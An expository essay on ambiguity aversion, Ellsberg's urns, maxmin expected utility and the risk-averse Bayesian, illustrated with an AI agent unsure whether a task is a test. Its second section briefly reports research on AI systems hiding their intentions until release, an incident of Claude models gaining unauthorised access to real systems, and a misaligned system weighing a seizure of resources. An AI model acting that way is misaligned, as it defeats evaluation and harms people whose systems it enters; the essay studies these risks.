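# Whether a Bayesian agent can be as cautious about unknown odds as an ambiguity-averse one

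## Known odds, unknown odds and an AI that cannot tell a test from real use

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown. Someone betting on a fair coin knows the exact odds, while someone betting on the verdict in a stranger's lawsuit does not. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, whichever way one bets on the unknown ones. This preference is hard to reconcile with the standard account of rational choice, in which the ideal chooser is a Bayesian agent. Such an agent holds one probability distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and maximises expected utility. To this agent, a chance it knows to be one half and a chance it only estimates at one half seem to be worth the same.

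AI developers routinely make their systems act under unknown odds. They test a system in simulations before release, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that this practice assumes the system cannot distinguish the simulation from the real world, since otherwise it might hide its intentions until after release. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a developer that deliberately obscures whether a task is real or part of a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, model a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied, releases a second copy, and neither copy can tell which one it is. The released copy is in effect an agent that cannot recall having been tested. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it forgets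 information it once had, and here the forgetting leaves the AI unable to tell which of two identical-looking decision points it is at. These researchers worry about a system with bad aims that behaves well only when observed. But a system with perfectly good aims also faces a difficulty here, because it must act without being told the odds that it is in a test.

### Proceed or ask

Suppose an AI agent has done most of a task and the next step is irreversible, such as deleting a set of records. It can proceed or ask a person first. It cannot tell whether the task is a test or real use. Proceeding is worth +1 in a test, where the records are dummies and the work gets finished, and −9 in real use, where somebody may need the records. Asking is worth 0 in both cases.

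Write p for the agent's probability that the task is real. The expected value of proceeding is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p,

which is above zero only if p is below 0.1. At p = 0.05 proceeding is worth 0.5 and the agent goes ahead. At p = 0.2 it is worth −1 and the agent asks, even though it thinks a test four times as likely as real use. The agent needs no special dislike of risk to behave this way, and no dislike of unknown odds either. The loss is nine times the gain, and multiplication does the rest.

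An agent can sometimes estimate p from how often it will be tested and how often it will be used. In one illustration, Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then, if no fault shows up, uses it 10,000 times. An agent that knew those figures, and could not tell any of the 11,000 occasions apart, might reasonably put p at 10/11, or about 0.91. Proceeding would then be worth about −8.1. Without such figures, the agent has to rely on the look of the task and the wording of its instructions, and these can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

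### Utility, risk aversion and spread

The numbers +1, −9 and 0 were utilities, so they already included the agent's attitude to risk. With money or other resources, that attitude has to be specified separately. Expected utility theory does this by assigning each outcome x a utility u(x). A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, a gamble that pays 100 with probability one half and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

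The same agent gets a utility of about 7.07 from a sure payment of 50, so it prefers the sure 50 to the gamble, even though the gamble also pays 50 on average. This preference is called risk aversion, and in expected utility theory it comes from a concave utility function, where each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before. An agent whose utility equals the amount of money would be indifferent between the two options, and economists call such an agent risk neutral.

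A convenient measure of risk aversion is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount an agent values as much as a given gamble. For the square-root agent, the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 25, because √25 = 5. The agent would give up half of the gamble's average value to avoid the uncertainty.

Gambles can also differ in riskiness when neither is a sure thing. The gamble on 0 or 100 has the same average, 50, as one that pays 25 or 75 at even odds, but its outcomes lie further apart. Such a change, which adds risk without changing the average, is called a mean-preserving spread. The square-root agent values the narrow gamble at about 46.7 and the wide one at 25. More generally, Halevy and Feltkamp (2005) note in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser is also averse to mean-preserving spreads.

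Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that companies should try to train AI systems to be risk averse in resources, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Suppose a system whose goals differed from its makers' had an even chance of seizing everything and would otherwise end up with nothing. A risk-neutral system would cooperate only if it were offered at least half of everything. The square-root agent would accept a quarter, and an agent with a more sharply curved utility function would accept even less. This argument doesn't depend on unknown odds, because the system dislikes the gamble even though it knows its chance of success or has settled on a figure for it.

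### Ellsberg's two urns

The idea that unknown odds might deserve separate treatment predates the example that made it famous. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. By the 1950s the distinction had become much less persuasive, because Frank Ramsey and then Leonard Savage had shown how to infer a person's probabilities from their choices. Someone who would rather stake the same prize on rain than on the home team winning thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had a probability for every event, even when there are no statistics to go on.

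In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that this method cannot handle. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The chooser knows that one urn holds 50 of each colour but has no information about the proportion in the other, which could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. This report calls them the known urn and the unknown urn, because Ellsberg numbers the unknown urn first and Halevy and Feltkamp number it second. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100 and a wrong one wins nothing.

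Asked which colour they would rather bet on within either urn, people are typically indifferent. Asked which urn they would rather draw from, most choose the known urn when betting on red, and most also choose it when betting on black. No probability fits this pair of answers:

- Preferring the known urn for red implies that P(red in the unknown urn) is below ½.
- Preferring the known urn for black implies that P(black in the unknown urn) is below ½.

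The two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half. The argument does not depend on the size of the prize or on how the chooser feels about money. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) give the same proof in their survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. They call people ambiguity neutral if they are indifferent between known and unknown odds, and ambiguity loving if they prefer unknown odds, as a few of the people Ellsberg met did.

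In his second problem, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win on yellow. These preferences violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which holds that an event in which both options pay the same should make no difference to the choice between them. Adding yellow changes the bet on black from unknown odds to a known two-thirds chance of winning, and changes the bet on red from known odds to unknown ones.

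The 1961 paper is thin evidence about human behaviour. Ellsberg gathered his answers, in his own words, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and several of the people he asked were eminent theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu stuck to the axioms. Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tried him, was among those who broke them and on reflection wanted to go on doing so. Ellsberg was looking for people who understood the contradiction and did not regard their choices as a mistake, and for that purpose a few careful respondents may be more useful than a large sample of hasty ones.

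The urns differed in the quality of the information about their odds, which Ellsberg called ambiguity. He took it to depend on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. He ruled out the explanation that people looked only at the worst possible result, because that result, winning nothing, was the same for every bet. Ambiguity is a matter of degree. When people had first drawn a small sample from the unknown urn, say two red balls and two black, they were a little less reluctant to bet on it, but they would still pay much less than they would to draw from the known urn. Ellsberg described this attitude as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than one's best estimates would indicate. The best-known formula for it is the maxmin rule, which values each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

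### The urns as a choice among three options

The unknown urn has a direct counterpart for an AI agent. Let "real" take the place of red and "test" the place of black, and give the agent three options:

| Option | Pays 1 if | Bayesian's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Real option | the task is real | p |
| Test option | the task is a test | 1 − p |
| Coin option | a device with a known chance of one half comes up | ½ |

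A losing option is worth 0. Suppose an agent has to deliver a report and has three ways to send it. The live channel works only if the task is real, and the test log works only if the task is a test. The third route fails half of the time, whether or not the task is a test.

An ambiguity-averse agent prefers the unreliable route to both the real option and the test option. A Bayesian never strictly prefers it to both, because the unreliable route wins with probability one half, and the other two win with probabilities p and 1 − p, at least one of which is one half or more. At p = 0.3, for example, the Bayesian takes the test option and wins with probability 0.7. The three options tie only at p = 0.5. Even then, raising the prize on the real and test options from 1 to 1.01 is enough to make the Bayesian reject the unreliable route, while an agent with more than slight ambiguity aversion would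 still take it.

Doubt about p does not change the Bayesian's answer. Suppose the agent thinks its developers run either very few tests, making the chance of real use 0.8, or a great many, making it 0.2, and finds the two equally likely. Its chance of winning with the real option is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as with the coin. Ellsberg allowed that a person facing the unknown urn could reason this way too, by asking how likely it was that the experimenter had rigged the urn and in which direction. His point was that even after all such evidence has gone into the estimate, one can still ask how reliable the estimate is. The Bayesian calculation does not use the answer to that question.

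Risk aversion does not yet help either, because every option pays 1 or 0. With only two possible payoffs, expected utility depends only on the chance of winning and rises with it, however curved the utility function is. The square-root agent and the risk-neutral agent therefore rank the three options identically.

### Three things that go by the name of caution

An agent that stops and asks in the proceed-or-ask problem could be any of at least three quite different kinds. The first is a risk-neutral Bayesian that puts the probability of real use at p = 0.2, so proceeding has a negative expected value. The second has p = 0.08 and would proceed if it were risk-neutral, since the expected value would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But suppose that +1 and −9 are amounts of money, and that its concave utility function counts each unit lost as twice a unit gained. The loss then has a utility of −18, proceeding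 is worthwhile only if p is below 1/19, or about 0.053, and the agent asks. The third has no single p, only a range from 0.01 to 0.15. It decides by the least favourable value, 0.15, at which proceeding is worth −0.5.

People would ordinarily call all three agents cautious. The risk-neutral agent chooses the safe act only because that act has the higher expected payoff. The agent with the concave utility function dislikes spread in its payoffs. The agent with the range of probabilities responds to not knowing the odds, and only this response can amount to ambiguity aversion. The literature does not always use separate terms for these kinds of caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses ambiguity aversion as one of several varieties of risk aversion, though it does distinguish an agent who minds variance only when unsure of the probabilities from one who minds it because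 it brings bad outcomes.

The agents respond differently to new information. If a trustworthy source tells each one that the chance of real use is exactly 0.08, the risk-neutral Bayesian lowers its estimate from 0.2 and proceeds. The agent with the range now has a single figure and also proceeds. The agent that dislikes spread has learned nothing new and keeps asking.

Without such an intervention, the proceed-or-ask problem cannot reveal ambiguity aversion, because the unknown odds can hurt the agent in only one direction. A Bayesian with a higher p would do whatever an ambiguity-averse agent does there. A Bayesian cannot imitate the ambiguity-averse agent this way in the three-option problem, because becoming more pessimistic about the real option makes it more optimistic about the test option by the same amount. This is why the definition of ambiguity aversion requires a preference for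 known odds whichever way the bet goes, and why a preference for asking first, however strong, does not establish it.

The arithmetic above rules out a Bayesian having a reason to take the coin over both of the other options when there is only one bet with one prize. Halevy and Feltkamp argue that a risk-averse Bayesian can have such a reason if it sees the bet as possibly one of several whose odds all depend on the same unknown.

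## Maxmin expected utility and the caution it produces

An established alternative to the risk-averse Bayesian that Halevy and Feltkamp describe is an agent that never settles on one probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, used such an agent to explain the usual answers to Ellsberg's problem. The agent has too little information about the unknown urn to form a single prior (a probability distribution held before further evidence arrives), so it treats a set of priors as possible and values each bet by the least favourable one. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility and usually cite the version of the paper published in 1989.

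Write C for the set of distributions, f for an option, f(s) for what the option yields in state s, and u for the utility function. The value of the option is

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. The agent works out V for every available option and takes the highest. When there are only two states, test and real, each distribution comes down to a single number p, the chance of real use, and C is a range of values for p. Expected utility is then a straight line in p, so its lowest point lies at one end of the range.

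The idea was older. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald recommended a worst-case rule for problems where a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it, and in 1961 Cedric Smith suggested working with an interval of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler added a set of axioms, which are conditions on an agent's choices that imply the formula.

### The axiom that the rule gives up

The axioms concern mixtures of options. A half-and-half mixture of two options is itself an option, in which a fair coin decides which of the two pays out, whatever the state. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Independence takes the place of Savage's sure-thing principle in this setting.

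Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when h, the option mixed in, is a sure thing that yields the same outcome in every state. They argue that people can picture mixing with a sure thing more easily than mixing with an arbitrary option, and that full independence ignores hedging.

The three-option problem shows the difference. Let the agent's range for p run from 0.2 to 0.8, treat the prizes as utilities, and raise the prize on the test option from 1 to 1.1. The improved test option is worth 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 and the real option is worth 0.2, so the agent prefers the improved test option. Now mix each of them half-and-half with the ordinary test option:

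- The improved test option becomes an option with an expected payoff of 1.05 in a test and nothing in real use, which is worth 0.21.
- The real option becomes an option with an expected payoff of 0.5 in a test and 0.5 in real use, which is worth 0.5.

The agent's preference has reversed, which could never happen to a Bayesian. If the agent instead mixes both options with a sure 0.5, their values become 0.36 and 0.35, and the agent keeps its original preference. A sure payoff adds the same expected utility under every distribution in the set, so it cannot change which distribution is least favourable.

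Under the other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two options must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one alone. The ordinary real and test options are worth 0.2 each, but their half-and-half mixture is worth 0.5, because low values of p make the real option worse and the test option better. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes uncertainty aversion as a preference for diversification. A Bayesian also satisfies the axiom, but trivially, since it values the mixture exactly as much as either option alone.

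The remaining axioms also belong to expected utility theory. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive, it never ranks an option lower than another if it does at least as well in every state, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it is not indifferent to everything. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions reproduce its choices through the formula, and that this set is unique. The main step in their proof is constructing the set, C. For each option, they find a distribution under which that option's expected utility equals the value the agent gives it, and every other option's expected utility is at least the value the agent gives that other option. C consists of these distributions, together with their averages and limits.

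### What a single choice can show

If p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the maxmin agent values the real option at 0.2, the test option at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the coin option at 0.5. It chooses the coin, and would switch only if the prize on the other two rose above 2.5. It evaluates the real option as if p were 0.2 and the test option as if p were 0.8. Nobody could believe both, so the agent's caution does not come from a single pessimistic belief about p.

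In the proceed-or-ask problem, suppose the chance p of real use lies between 0.05 and 0.3. Proceeding is worth 1 − 10p, which ranges from 0.5 down to −2, and asking is worth 0. A maxmin agent values proceeding at its worst case, −2, so it asks. A Bayesian that puts p at 0.175, the midpoint of the range, values proceeding at −0.75 and also asks. A Bayesian that puts p at 0.08 values it at 0.2 and proceeds. Asking is therefore consistent with both a maxmin agent and a Bayesian one.

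The same is true of every choice between two options. Suppose a maxmin agent picks f over g. Under the distribution in its set that is least favourable to g, g's expected utility equals its maxmin value. The expected utility of f under that distribution is at least f's own maxmin value, which is at least as high as g's. So a Bayesian agent that held that distribution would also rate f at least as highly as g.

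No Bayesian can match certain patterns of preference across several comparisons, such as strictly preferring the coin option to both the real option and the test option.

Even then, the agent need not be following the maxmin rule. Bariletto and colleagues describe a broader family called variational preferences, in which the agent considers every distribution but adds a penalty to the expected utility that grows as the distribution becomes less plausible. The maxmin rule is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. With a penalty of 2 × (p − 0.5)², for example, the real and test options are worth 0.375 each, and this agent also takes the coin. Raising the stakes would distinguish the two agents. If every prize is ten times as large, the maxmin agent values the real option at 2, still a fifth of the prize. The agent with the penalty values it at 0.5,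 a twentieth of the prize, because the possible loss has grown while the penalty has stayed the same. One cautious act therefore never proves that an agent has maxmin preferences, which would take a series of choices with varying stakes and available hedges.

### What the set of distributions stands for

One natural reading of the set C is that it contains every distribution the agent's information has not ruled out. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow this reading. C is then the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, and their theorem supports Wald's rule. They also offer a more subjective reading, in which C replaces a Bayesian's single prior when the agent cannot settle on one.

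Bariletto and colleagues note that the size of the set the theorem extracts from an agent's choices reflects both how little the agent knows and how much it dislikes not knowing. Suppose one agent has good evidence that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and looks only at the worst case in that range. A second agent has no evidence, so p could be anything from 0 to 1, but it is less pessimistic. It gives a weight of 0.4 to an even chance and 0.6 to the worst case. It values the real option at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, as the first agent does. The two also agree on every other option, so their choices reveal the same set even though their evidence and tastes differ. The formula describes an agent's choices and may not describe its reasoning. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007), in *Rationality of Belief*, point out that the agent only behaves as if it were minimising over a set of priors.

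Whatever the set stands for, its size fixes how cautious the agent is. A larger set gives the minimum more distributions to run over, so the value of an option can only fall or stay the same. A sure thing keeps its value throughout. In the three-option problem, widening the range around one half has this effect:

| Range for p | Value of the real option and of the test option | Prize above which the agent gives up the coin |
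|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | no prize is large enough |

At the top of the table the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. At the bottom it follows the maximin rule, ignoring probability and judging the real and test options only by their worst possible outcomes. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an article on how regulators should act when they cannot assign probabilities, calls that rule tempting but sees serious problems with it. Hansen and Sargent argue in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that attending only to one's best guesses is naive, while attending only to the worrying outcomes leads to extreme policies that do badly in normal conditions. A developer who gave an AI agent a range for p would therefore be setting how cautious it was, as well as recording what it knew.

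### Large gambles at known odds

Maxmin agents are cautious about unknown odds and about nothing else. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, built an example around this in *Knightian uncertainty*, one of a series of posts from 2014 arguing against the rule. An agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B:

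| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average +$3) | +$2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average +$5) | +$10 |

Suppose the agent's utility is linear in money and it has no idea which box it faces, so its set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Drawer A is then worth $3 and drawer B is worth $2, so the agent opens drawer A and loses $1,000 99% of the time. A risk-neutral Bayesian that thought the boxes equally likely would value A at $4 and B at $6, so it would open drawer B and take the small sure gain.

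Soares concludes that the rule makes the agent cautious about one arbitrary part of its uncertainty and lets it gamble freely with the rest. He argues that the right way to avoid ruinous bets is to adjust the utilities. But the maxmin formula contains a utility function too. If that function is concave enough that the agent dislikes a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000, the agent opens drawer B under either rule. If the amounts are already utilities, drawer A is the better one in box 1, and a Bayesian that thought box 1 more than five times as likely as box 2 would also open A. The example does show that maxmin preferences are no substitute for risk aversion, so someone who wants an AI agent to avoid catastrophic gambles at known odds has to provide for that separately.

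### Whether a rational agent needs a single probability

The defence of the maxmin rule begins with Ellsberg's point that a Bayesian's estimate does not show how reliable it is. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. You have tossed one a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and a stranger has just handed you the other. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of one half for both coins.

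For the coins, symmetry at least makes one half the obvious choice, but most practical questions have no such symmetry. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an impending war. Past wars are not repetitions of one experiment, so their frequency is a poor guide, and people know too much about war and peace to treat them as equally likely. They argue that picking a precise probability in such cases may be irrational, because the evidence doesn't support that number over nearby ones.

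*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives a more everyday case. John and Lisa are both 70, both smoke, and have the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings. In May 2010, five online calculators put John's risk of heart disease over the next ten years at 25 to 53 per cent, and Lisa's at 11 to 27 per cent. Savage's axioms imply that John should act on some probability, but they don't help him choose among the five. With estimates that far apart, someone could reasonably buy insurance or decline it.

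Gilboa and colleagues also doubt that consistency amounts to rationality, because a person may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be deluded. They give the example of a graduate student who is certain he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors cannot recognise his talent.

Critics usually reply that one still has to act. Soares accepts that people's probabilities are imprecise and that they should often expect to revise them. He takes this as a reason to widen one's error bars, look for more information, and act on the best available estimate when it is time to decide. But an agent can act without assigning a single probability to each event. The maxmin agent can also rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require both. Its preferences need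 not satisfy the full independence axiom, so a critic needs an argument for that axiom in particular.

Soares raises a more damaging objection about the choice of the set. Suppose Anabel has finished a tennis match, and a trusted friend hands you a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly if she won. You have not yet worked out whether it is true, but a perfect reasoner would give her victory a probability of 0 or 1. If you put both values in your set, the maxmin rule has you refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one.

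A defender can answer that the set need not contain every conclusion a perfect reasoner might reach. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the agent would back either player at odds better than about 2.3 to 1. But the axioms don't require that range, just as Savage's axioms don't require a prior of one half, so the endpoints are open to the same complaint of arbitrariness as a Bayesian's prior. A set is still much easier to defend when the evidence supplies the endpoints, as the calculators do for John, than when the agent has to invent them.

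Soares's other main argument is that an agent this cautious turns down bets that make money on average. In the opening post of the series, published under his username, So8res, a friend believes that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. He can pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1.10 on heads, or 50 cents for one that returns $1.10 on tails. Either ticket alone has a worst-case value of 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.50, a loss of 6 cents, so he refuses it. He buys the two together, because the pair costs $1 and returns $1.10 however the coin lands. A Bayesian whose utility equals the amount of money always wants at least one of the tickets, and at even odds each is worth 5 cents on average.

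The Bayesian gets richer, by about 5 cents a ticket, if it meets many coins and their biases even out, but it loses up to 6 cents a ticket if somebody chooses the coins to suit the seller. Soares says that he would be just as defensive against a known adversary, so the disagreement is about cases where the agent has no information either way. In those cases, the argument from results depends on the biases evening out, and the friend says he doesn't know that they will. His position is weaker if he can choose his ticket by flipping a fair coin, since he would then gain 5 cents on average whatever the bias.

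Soares also objects that a maxmin agent must stay defensive forever, however well things go, but this is true only if its set of distributions never shrinks. A thousand tosses of a coin can narrow the range of probabilities it considers for heads to almost nothing. However, updating a set of distributions causes other problems, and can even lead an agent to turn down free information.

None of this settles whether people who avoid unknown odds are making a mistake. Soares calls their aversion a bias and attributes much of it to suspicion, since anyone who offers a bet on an obscure match may know more about it than the person taking the bet. A Bayesian with the same suspicion would also decline. Ordinary dislike of risk and loss accounts for more of the aversion. These factors may well explain the aversion in many real bets, but they do not show that whatever aversion remains is irrational.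 Hansen and Sargent observe that several axiom systems for choice under uncertainty now have a claim to define rationality, and they suggest speaking of "prudent" decisions instead. On that view, the case against the maxmin rule is only as strong as the case for the full independence axiom. Soares's examples show the drawbacks of giving up that axiom, but not that they always outweigh the benefits.

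Soares's case for the Bayesian is stronger where he explains the friend's behaviour without the maxmin rule. If each ticket cost $1,000,000 and paid $2,000,001, Soares would refuse either ticket alone but accept the pair, even though he gives heads a definite probability. Losing a million dollars would hurt him far more than winning a million would help, while the two tickets together yield a sure dollar. The same explanation is strained at 50 cents, where a Bayesian at even odds would refuse a single ticket only if each cent lost mattered more to him than 1.2 cents gained. When the stakes are large enough, though, a concave utility function is enough to make a Bayesian refuse each bet alone and accept both together.

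## Why a risk-averse Bayesian avoids unknown odds shared by several problems

Risk aversion makes no difference to a single bet that pays a fixed prize or nothing. When one choice settles two bets, the agent can win both, lose both or win just one, and a risk-averse agent cares how the total winnings are spread across those outcomes. Halevy and Feltkamp use this to show how a Bayesian can have reason to avoid the unknown urn. They keep Ellsberg's urns and prizes but let the agent's choice apply to several draws.

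### Two draws, one colour

Suppose there are two known urns, each holding 50 red and 50 black balls, and two unknown urns with the same composition. The agent chooses which pair to draw from and which colour to bet on. It then draws one ball from each urn in the pair and receives $100 for every ball of the chosen colour. Drawing twice from a single urn, putting the first ball back before the second draw, would give the same odds.

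Two draws from the known urns are like two tosses of a fair coin. The agent wins nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4.

For the unknown urns, let p be the share of balls in the chosen colour. The agent wins both bets with probability p², neither with probability (1 − p)², and exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p). A Bayesian who does not know p averages these probabilities over its prior. Halevy and Feltkamp's agent treats all 101 possible compositions as equally likely, which gives an average p² of 0.335. If p is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chances of winning both bets, neither, and exactly one are each 1/3.

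| Total payoff | Chance with the known urns | Chance with the unknown urns |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both pairs pay $100 on average, but with the unknown urns the middle result is less likely by 1/6 and each extreme is more likely by 1/12. This is a mean-preserving spread, so every risk-averse agent prefers the known urns. The figures are the same for red and for black, so the agent prefers the known urns whichever colour it bets on. An agent with one prior therefore produces the pattern that no single probability could explain for one draw.

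For a square-root agent and prizes of one unit, the expected utilities are:

- known urns: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × √2 ≈ 0.854
- unknown urns: ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × √2 ≈ 0.805

With prizes of $100, the agent's certainty equivalent for the pair of bets is about $72.90 when the odds are known and about $64.80 when they are unknown, a difference of about $8.

The extra spread arises because the two results are correlated. Before drawing, the agent gives red a probability of 1/2. If the first ball is red, that is evidence that the urns contain many red balls, and the agent's probability that the second is red rises to 2/3. The agent is therefore more likely to win both bets or lose both. With the known urns, the first draw doesn't change the agent's probability for the second, so a win more often makes up for a loss.

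The same thing happens in the three-option problem if the agent has to choose one option for two tasks. Suppose that each task is real with the same unknown probability p, that the tasks are independent given p, and that the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The real option then wins twice with probability ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34, once with probability 0.32, and never with probability 0.34. For the square-root agent, the real and test options each have an expected utility of about 0.801, while the coin option, with a separate toss for each task, has 0.854. With a single task, a prize of 1.01 on the real and test options was enough to make any Bayesian give up the coin. With two tasks, the square-root agent keeps the coin until that prize rises above about 1.14.

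The argument for the urns requires only an aversion to mean-preserving spreads, which many theories of choice besides expected utility theory allow. In the 1999 working paper that preceded their article, Halevy and Feltkamp give the example of Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which an agent can be risk averse even though its utility rises in proportion to its wealth.

### How doubt about the odds enters the calculation

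For a single bet, the Bayesian's expected utility is

p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0),

where u(1) is the utility of winning one prize and u(0) the utility of winning nothing. This is a straight line in p. Averaging a straight line over a prior gives its height at the average p, so the spread of the prior drops out.

For two bets, Halevy and Feltkamp write expected utility, given p, as

U(p) = p² × [u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)] + 2p × [u(1) − u(0)] + u(0).

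This is a quadratic. The number multiplying p² compares the gain in utility from the second prize, u(2) − u(1), with the gain from the first, u(1) − u(0). For a risk-averse agent the second prize adds less, so the number is negative and the curve is concave. For the square-root agent, it is 1.414 − 2 = −0.586, which gives

U(p) = 2p − 0.586p².

The curve's height is 0.377 at p = 0.2, 0.854 at p = 0.5 and 1.225 at p = 0.8. The average of the first and last heights is only 0.801, so the agent loses more if p falls from 0.5 to 0.2 than it gains if p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. An agent with this curve dislikes uncertainty about p for the same reason that it dislikes uncertainty about money.

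The argument depends entirely on this curve. The agent still has one prior, averages over it in the ordinary way, and has no separate preference for known probabilities. But its choice depends on how spread out the prior is as well as on the prior's average. So the reliability of the estimate, which Ellsberg thought a Bayesian had to ignore, affects the Bayesian's choice when two bets depend on the same p.

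In 1987, the economist Uzi Segal had obtained a curve in p from a model in which the agent replaces the probability of winning with a decision weight, f(p), that need not equal p. If f has the right shape, even a single bet produces Ellsberg's pattern, but the agent no longer maximises expected utility. Halevy and Feltkamp leave the probabilities unchanged and get the curve from an ordinary utility function, but their explanation requires at least two bets.

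### Larger bundles and other priors

For a bundle of r draws, the known urns give the familiar binomial distribution, with most of the probability near r/2 wins. The unknown urns, under a uniform prior, give every number of wins from 0 to r the same probability. Halevy and Feltkamp derive this by averaging the binomial chance of k wins over all values of p:

C(r, k) × ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵏ dp = [r! / (k!(r − k)!)] × [k!(r − k)! / (r + 1)!] = 1/(r + 1),

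where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the r draws win, and the integral runs from 0 to 1.

We can also show this without the integral. We pick r + 1 numbers at random between 0 and 1, call the first one p, and count each of the others as a win if it is smaller than p. Given p, each of the others wins with probability p, like a draw from the urn. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the r + 1, from smallest to largest, so the number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to r.

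| Bets in the bundle | Chance of no wins, known urns | Chance of no wins, unknown urns | Variance of wins, known urns | Variance of wins, unknown urns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 1.25 | 2.917 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 2.5 | 10 |

With one bet the two distributions are identical, and the gap between them widens with every bet that the agent adds.

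The result does not depend on the uniform prior. For any bundle size, the agent's expected utility given p is an average of the utilities of winning 0 to r prizes, weighted by their binomial chances. This average is a Bernstein polynomial in p. Komisarski and Rajba (2018), in *A sharpening of a problem on Bernstein polynomials and convex function*, use the fact that these polynomials keep the curvature of the function they start from. A concave utility function therefore makes expected utility concave in p, so a risk-averse agent with any prior likes the unknown urns no better than known urns whose share of red equals the prior's average.

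A further theorem makes it possible to rank degrees of doubt. It comes from *Convex ordering of Pólya random variables and monotonicity of the error estimate* (Meleşteu, Pascu and Pascu, 2022), which is about approximating functions, not ambiguity. The theorem concerns a Pólya urn, to which one returns each ball drawn along with extra balls of the same colour. For a given starting mix and number of draws, adding more balls each time makes the number of red draws riskier without changing its average.

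Draws from Pólya's urn can have the same odds as draws from an unknown urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw the ball is returned and one more of the same colour is added. The chance of red is then one half on the first draw and 2/3 on a draw that follows a red one, just as under the uniform prior. If no balls are added, it is a known urn. If nine are added each time, the chance that the second ball matches the first is 10/11. The chances of winning zero, one or two times are then 5/11, 1/11 and 5/11, as they are for an agent that strongly suspects the unknown urns are nearly all one colour. Within this family of priors, more doubt about p always makes the bundle less attractive to a risk-averse agent. Meleşteu and colleagues allow any starting mix, so the same ranking holds for unknown odds that average 30 per cent or 90 per cent.

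### Why correlation is enough

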